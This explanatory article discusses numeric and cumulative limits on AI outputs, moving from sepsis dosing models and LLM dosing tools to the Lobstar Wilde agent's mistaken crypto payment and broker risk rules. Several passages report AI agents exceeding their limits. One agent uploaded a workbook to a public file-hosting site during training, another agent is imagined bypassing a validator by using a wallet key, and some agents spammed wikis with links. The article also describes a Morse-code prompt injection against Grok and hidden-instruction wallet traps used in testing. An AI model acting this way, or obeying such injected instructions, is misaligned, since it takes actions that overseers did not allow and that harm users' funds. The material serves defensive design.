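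In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) looked for sudden changes in the recommendations of a neural network that was not a language model. They trained it on American hospital records with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results. At each step, the network chose one of five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians had used all five levels, so an output limit on the dose alone would have accepted every recommendation. The researchers counted the patients who would have moved between the lowest and highest levels in a single step.

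| | Clinicians | Original network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the largest possible jump, out of 2,160 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The original network saw the patient's current condition but not how the dose had just changed. Jia and colleagues made two changes to the model. They added the change from the previous dose to its inputs, and they added a penalty to its training that grew with the size of any excessive jump:

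penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. The number of patients with the largest jump fell by 77.5%, but the network lost about three quarters of its estimated advantage over the clinicians. That advantage is uncertain because the researchers could not try the advice on patients and had to estimate the reward from past records.

The penalty misses large jumps that fall just below 0.75. For example, a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so the network isn't penalized for it and the count of largest jumps doesn't include it. The study's plots do show smaller changes overall, so the network did not simply replace penalized jumps with ones just below the threshold.

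A penalty in training only discourages jumps. A separate program could block them all by comparing each recommendation with the previous dose, like the rate limit in the runway monitor. However, it would also have blocked treatment that clinicians gave to 57 patients, some of whom may have needed it urgently. If the program rejected a dose and the pump stopped, the patient would suffer the sudden drop that the limit is meant to prevent. It would be safer to keep the previous dose running and call a clinician.

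The follow-up paper, *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (2021), first maps where the model's advice would enter the hospital's treatment workflow and identifies what could go wrong there, then derives requirements for the model. Someone has to know that changing a vasopressor dose quickly is dangerous before anyone can write a limit for it. Enforcing that limit also requires the previous dose, which a person asking a chatbot may not mention.

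### Fixing the inputs and the form of the answer

Designers can avoid the trouble of reading doses out of ordinary sentences by making users fill in a form. Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025), in *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, did this for anaemia in dialysis patients, who have too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors treat it with iron and with a drug that makes the body produce more red blood cells. The system, AnemiaCare HD, runs on a GPT model and works as follows:

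1. The clinician enters six values: haemoglobin, how fast it is changing, whether it is rising or falling, two measures of the body's iron (transferrin saturation and ferritin), and the current weekly dose of the red-cell drug.
2. If a value is missing or outside its permitted range, such as 5 to 15 grams per decilitre for haemoglobin, the system gives no dose and asks for clarification or a clinician's review.
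3. The model applies the hospital's written rules and fills in a fixed template with the drug dose, the iron dose, the timing and safety notes.
4. If the model suggests anything that the rules don't allow, a standard message asking for a clinician's review replaces the recommendation.

In the paper's example, haemoglobin is 8.7 and falling by 0.3 a week, transferrin saturation is 18% and ferritin is 150. The system raises the weekly dose of the red-cell drug from 40 to 50 micrograms and recommends five iron treatments of 200 mg each.

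Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues tested the system on simulated patients. With a loosely worded prompt, 96 of 300 recommendations (32%) followed the hospital's rules exactly. With the rules, input checks and template in place, all 300 recommendations in a second set did. The comparison is a little unfair to the first version, because a model can hardly follow a particular hospital's dose steps without being given the details. The perfect score is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%.

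The paper calls the system deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. The researchers set the temperature to 0, but that does not guarantee identical outputs, and they do not report running any case twice. The restrictions appear to be mostly instructions in the prompt. If so, the model that chooses the dose also enforces the limits on it, whereas the taxiing aircraft had a separate monitor.

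A later study from the same division of the Mayo Clinic did include repeats. Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, gave GPT-4 the hospital's rules for tacrolimus, a drug that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney. A stricter prompt raised agreement with the rules from 73% to 92% of 288 simulated cases and reduced potentially harmful errors from 40 to 3. But only 183 of 211 repeated cases (87%) received identical answers. The three remaining potentially harmful errors all occurred near a threshold in the rules. In two of them, the drug level was high enough that the patient should have skipped a dose, but the model only reduced the dose.

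Bizer and colleagues also had ten cases in which the rules permitted a dose of 3.6 to 3.9 mg, but the doses came in steps of 0.5 mg. An output limit set to that range would reject every dose the patient could take.

Even a perfectly consistent system could give advice that is wrong for the patient. Suppose a clinician using AnemiaCare HD types a ferritin value of 150 when the laboratory reported 1,500. Both numbers lie within the permitted input range of 50 to 2,000, so the input limits would not catch the error. With the other values from the paper's example, the system would recommend a total of 1,000 mg of iron every time, in the correct template, although the rules forbid any iron when ferritin is above 1,200.

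The hospital's rules may be incomplete too. The rules printed in the paper give no iron dose for a patient with a transferrin saturation of 18% and a ferritin level of 250. They also allow changes to the red-cell drug only every two weeks, but the six inputs don't include the date of the last change, so the system can tell the clinician to wait two weeks but can't work out whether two weeks have passed. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues note that their test can't show whether patients would do better, since all the patients were simulated.

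They also acknowledge that an ordinary program could apply the same rules. They think the language model adds readable explanations and lets clinicians interact with the system in everyday language. It would be safer for the ordinary program to calculate the dose and the language model to explain it.

### Advice with no numeric range

Advice such as "see a doctor" or "start chemotherapy" has no numerical range, so testers mostly have to check whether it changes. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) repeated questions about the treatment of 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. Gemini 3 Pro's recommendation differed from its first answer in 12.8% of repeats, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5.2 and 30.2% for the much older GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations matched those of the hospital's team of specialists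 in 72 cases, and GPT-4o's matched in 78. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the more stable model was clearly not much more accurate.

Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether advice changes when only the description of the patient changes. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, took 100 patient messages and summaries and made four new versions of each. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added hesitant words such as "maybe" and "sort of", and one added expressive words such as "wow" and "really". The researchers removed cases in which gender mattered medically. Four models, including GPT-4, answered three yes-or-no questions about each version, on whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other resource.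 For comparison, 36 medical students answered the same questions. Three students assessed each version, and no student saw the same patient twice.

The students recommended care at home much more often than the models did. According to the study, the students were also less sensitive to gender and tone. The researchers measured this sensitivity with mutual information, which shows how much one can learn about the answer to the changed version from the answer to the original. They treated higher values as a sign of greater stability.

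Mutual information can be a misleading measure of stability when one answer is very common. Suppose a student says "yes" to half the patients and changes one answer in ten when the wording changes, equally often in each direction. The student scores 0.37. A model that says "yes" to 98% of patients and never changes an answer scores only 0.10, because its answers barely vary from patient to patient. In the study, the models recommended home care for almost nobody and extra resources for almost everybody, so their low scores may partly reflect these lopsided answers rather than instability.

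The second study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by measuring accuracy. It made similar changes to a larger collection, with 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases, and recruited ten qualified physicians instead of students. It treated the majority view of three physicians on the original version as the correct answer. It also asked each of five models three times and took the majority answer, which reduces variation between repeated answers but does not remove it.

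On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Expressive language lowered accuracy by 10 points for GPT-4o and by 16 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The models were already more likely than the physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and the changes often made this worse. If a clinic used such a model to sort patients' messages, its staff could end up with more work instead of less.

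GPT-4o wrote the changed versions, and some may have altered the medical meaning. For example, a doctor may have good reason to decide differently when a patient sounds less sure about a symptom. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of change. The overall figure also includes the question about managing at home.

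| | Should the patient come in? | Does the patient need a test or referral? | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |

The physicians' result is close to zero largely because the researchers selected cases in which the physicians did not change their minds, so it is less informative than the models' results. Two models lost 13 points or more on cases where the new wording gave most physicians no reason to change their advice. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was the most stable but had the lowest accuracy on the original cases. All five models are now old, so the drops may differ in size for current ones.

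A clinic could run the same test on each incoming message. Software would remove the patient's gender where it is medically irrelevant, rewrite the message in a neutral tone, and pass the case to a nurse if the advice changed. The clinic could also limit the output based on the input, for example by never allowing "manage at home" for a patient who reports chest pain, though such a rule would cover only the dangers that someone had thought of.

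However, unchanged advice is not always a good sign. In another part of the 2025 study, Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4 turn 100 case descriptions into conversations between a patient and a doctor, then summarise what the patient had said. The medical students recommended home care over 30% more often when given the summaries than when given the original descriptions, and tests and other resources about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. One explanation the researchers offer is that the summaries left out or played down important symptoms. If so, the students were responding to the loss of information, and a sensitivity test that assumed the summaries kept the original meaning would wrongly favour the models.

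## An AI agent's mistaken payment and how payment limits work

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth at least $250,000 on paper, to a stranger who had asked for about $310. The published accounts mention no limit on the size of the agent's payments, although payments are easy to limit because each is a number with a unit.

### What happened

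Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents. According to *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, an article on the crypto news site SolanaFloor, Pash gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make no mistakes. A blockchain is a shared public record of transactions, and payments on it are generally irreversible.

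Strangers then created a joke currency called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of all the tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money on X. On 22 February a user called "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all the LOBSTAR it had, about 52.4 million tokens. He sold them within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000.

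Reports of the value differ because the price was moving. ForkLog, another crypto news site, puts the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 when it published its article. SolanaFloor gives $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer, but the agent mentioned a quarter of a million in a post just afterwards, which supports the lower figure. Both figures are the market price multiplied by the number of tokens, but few people were trading LOBSTAR, so selling that many at once pushed the price down.

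### Two explanations

One explanation is a decimal error. An X user called Branch suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number from another program and sent 52,439,000. ForkLog reports this as a suggestion, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, states it as fact.

Pash gives a different explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*:

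1. The name of a tool in the agent's conversation exceeded a limit of 200 characters. The company running the language model rejected every further request, so Pash had to start a new session.
2. The agent's personality and notes survived in files. Its knowledge of the 5% gift did not, because it had never written that down.
3. Pash told the agent to read its old conversations. It picked up the habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the state of its wallet.
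4. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked the balance only afterwards. It treated all 52 million tokens as the new purchase and sent them.

Pash's explanation fits the transfer better than a thousandfold error does, because the agent sent its whole balance. A thousandfold error would have done that only if the intended gift happened to be a thousandth of the balance. But the explanation depends on Pash's word, since the article includes no logs, and SolanaFloor reports that some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The transfer and the sale are better established because they are recorded on the public blockchain.

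Other descriptions of the cause are weaker evidence. The agent posted that it had tried to send four dollars, although the request was for 4 SOL. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the transfer to a misread request, but that summary is AI-generated.

### Limits that would have stopped the transfer

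The next table applies five possible limits, with invented settings, to the gift the agent intended and the one it made.

| Limit | Intended gift, about $310 | Actual gift, 52.4 million tokens | What the software needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $1,000 per payment | accepts | rejects | the token's price |
| At most 5% of the token balance | accepts | rejects | the balance |
| Within 10% of the amount requested | accepts | rejects | the request and the price |
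| No more tokens than the agent just bought | accepts | rejects | the balance before and after the purchase |
| Approved recipients only | rejects | rejects | a list of recipients |

The transfer was at least 250 times the $1,000 cap, so even a much higher cap would have caught it. Rejecting the payment would be better than clamping it to the cap, because clamping would still have sent the stranger $1,000, about three times what he asked for.

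Capping each payment at a share of the balance doesn't require knowing the token's price, but it can block a payment the agent meant to make. If the agent had owned no LOBSTAR before its purchase, the intended gift would have been 100% of the balance and the cap would have blocked it. The cap also shrinks with the balance, so it never stops a series of payments that each stay within it. Fourteen payments, each 5% of the remaining balance, remove more than half the money.

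Comparing the payment with the request would have shown that the payment was about 800 to 1,400 times too large, depending on the price. This check also needs a cap, because the stranger chose the amount requested. If he had asked for 4,000 SOL, a payment of 4,000 SOL would have passed the check.

The fourth limit is meant to prevent the error Pash describes. At the reported prices, $310 would have bought roughly 37,000 to 65,000 tokens. Software that subtracted the balance before the purchase from the balance after it would have calculated the number of tokens bought and blocked the transfer of 52.4 million.

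A sensitivity test that only reworded the request would probably have missed the error, because every copy of the agent would have seen the same balance and could have given the same wrong answer. Changing the requested amount would have been more revealing. A request for 8 SOL should produce a gift twice as large as a request for 4, but by Pash's account the agent would have sent everything in both cases.

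### Why a cap on the number of tokens fails

How much money an agent can send under a cap of one million tokens depends on the token. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes another incident, in which an attacker hid a transfer instruction in a Morse-code message and had the AI model Grok decode it. Grok passed the instruction to a bot with access to a wallet, and the bot sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens, worth about $150,000. At that price, a million DRB are worth $50. A million LOBSTAR were worth about $4,800 at the lower valuation, and a million SOL about $78 million.

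A separate cap for each token helps only while that token's price is stable. HodlFM reported that the total value of all LOBSTAR tokens fell to around $600,000 after the sale and soon recovered to more than $8 million. If an operator had capped payments at the number of tokens worth $500 when the price was lowest, the same cap would have allowed payments of more than $6,500 after the recovery.

Converting to dollars solves this if the software has a reliable price. A new token may have no price, and a few trades can move the price of a rarely traded token. The software should reject a payment when it can't find a price. If it records a missing price as zero, the dollar cap won't block any payment in that token, however large.

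### Why a single-payment cap needs a cumulative cap

An agent with a cap of $1,000 per payment can still lose $250,000 in 250 payments, or just over four hours at one payment a minute. A cumulative cap, such as $2,000 a day, limits the total over a period.

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a paper on agents that pay from crypto wallets, supports this with a proof that a safe authorisation must limit the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. A signed authorisation can let others take money later, so the paper compares what it permits with what the user had allowed.

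If a cumulative cap of $2,000 a day resets at midnight, an agent can spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after, so it is better to count spending over the last 24 hours. Simultaneous payments can also exceed the cap. Suppose an agent has spent $1,500 and requests two payments of $400 at once. If the software checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $1,900, but together they bring it to $2,300. The software therefore has to reserve the money when it approves a payment. It should also store the total outside the agent's session, or a crash like the one Pash describes could erase it.

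Agents also spend money on their own computing. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a simple query that should have used a few hundred tokens but used millions, because the model kept fetching a whole file. The bill came to several hundred dollars. Many small charges can add up to a bill like this, so only a cap on total spending would reliably prevent it.

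### Where the limit can sit

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it in the prompt, for example "never send more than $1,000". But the model may misapply the instruction or lose track of it. The instruction can also fail if the agent mistakes its whole balance for a $300 purchase, because the payment then appears to be within the limit. Pash's instruction to make no mistakes was a very vague limit of this kind.

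A developer can also put the limit in a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the values each may take. Many AI companies offer structured outputs, a service that makes the model follow the schema. As the model writes, software blocks any next piece of text that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest.

The major services differ in whether a schema can limit the size of a number:

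- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists minimums and maximums as supported, except on fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use. In strict mode, a schema with an unsupported feature returns an error.
- **Anthropic:** Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists them as unsupported, and a request that includes one returns an error.
- **Amazon Bedrock:** AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also lists them as unsupported.
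- **Google:** Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for both. Google Cloud's *Structured output* advises using fewer such limits if the service rejects a schema as too complex.

According to Anthropic, most of its software libraries remove numeric limits from a schema before sending it and add them to the field descriptions instead. Some of these libraries then check the answer against the original limits. If a library doesn't, a maximum of 500 is only an instruction in the prompt.

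dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, which a competing vendor last checked in February 2026, reports that Gemini silently ignores schema features it doesn't support. According to dottxt, these include the keyword for "less than", although Gemini supports the one for "at most". If that is still true, a developer who uses the wrong keyword gets neither a limit nor an error.

Even when a service enforces the maximum, the result can be misleading. Suppose the maximum is 500 and the model is about to write 52439. After "52", any further digit would make the number too large, so the software could force the model to stop. The payment of 52 would look normal and, as with clamping, the limit would hide the evidence of the error. A fixed schema also doesn't include the current price, the wallet's balance or the total already spent.

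A validator avoids these problems. It is ordinary software that works with any model, reads the finished answer, and can look up all of those figures before accepting or rejecting the payment. In an older forum thread, *New Function Calling with "Strict" has a problem with "minimum" integer type*, a developer complained that OpenAI's strict mode rejected minimums and was advised to remove the limit and check the number externally. That is still good advice for payments, even on services that now support numeric limits.

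But an agent can bypass a validator if it has another way to pay. For example, an agent that holds the wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises payments, could write a program that sends the money directly. The safest place for the limit is therefore the payment system itself, where it applies to every payment.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested limits at the point where a wallet signs a transaction. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model ten wallet tasks each. Six tasks contained hidden instructions or other traps, including a fake bridge (bridges move money between blockchains). Both models proposed a deposit into the fake bridge. The signing check blocked it, and so did a simple list of approved recipients. In a scripted version of the same attack, two checks that relied on a language model's judgement allowed the deposit.

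The models resisted most of the other traps without help, but the researchers had told them they were working on a test blockchain, which may have made them more careful. Twenty runs are also too few to show how often such a check would be needed.

### The limits that stockbrokers must apply

Stock trading has had compulsory limits of this kind for years. The United States Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must check orders before sending them and block those that

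- would take a customer or the broker over a total credit or capital limit set in advance
- exceed limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period
- appear to be duplicates.

With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off. This is like putting a payment limit in the payment system instead of in the agent. Like the 2011 bank guidance on models, the rule leaves the exact numbers to each firm. It doesn't cover a private crypto wallet such as Lobstar Wilde's.

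Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost about 465 million dollars in 45 minutes, was the first company the SEC penalised under the rule. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update reactivated old code on one of Knight's servers. That code no longer tracked how much of each customer's order it had already filled, so it kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in about 397 million shares.

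The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have let nearly all of them through. A cumulative limit could have stopped them. Knight had set such a limit, at $2 million, for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The account ended up with positions worth several billion dollars.

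In its October 2013 order, which imposed a $12 million penalty, the SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. Matching a payment to the request behind it applies the same idea. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

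### Actions with no natural range

Many of an agent's actions have no amount to limit. A one-sentence email can do great harm. Developers can restrict whom the agent emails or how many emails it sends per hour, but neither limit depends on the email's content. The length of a code change is also a poor guide to its danger, since adding one zero to a payment program can raise its cap from $1,000 to $10,000.

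Limits on volume work best when the harm comes from repetition. The programmer Simon Willison describes agents that posted test links on one wiki and later dumped lists of links on another, a dormant site for German developers. A single such edit does little damage, so a limit on edits per day would have prevented most of the harm.

Limits on destinations can help when a single action is harmful. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* cites an OpenAI agent that, during training, uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting site because its collaborators couldn't open the local copy. A list of permitted destinations could have blocked the upload, but only if the monitoring software had recognised it. The paper's software can't yet extract the destination from arbitrary code that an agent writes.

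For other actions, the remaining option is often to have a person approve them. A person can consider an action's purpose, which a size limit doesn't check. A false invoice for a normal amount can pass a dollar cap, a daily cap and a check against the amount requested. The gift of 4 SOL that Lobstar Wilde intended could also have passed all three, and only the list of approved recipients would have stopped the agent from paying for what Pash calls a made-up story.
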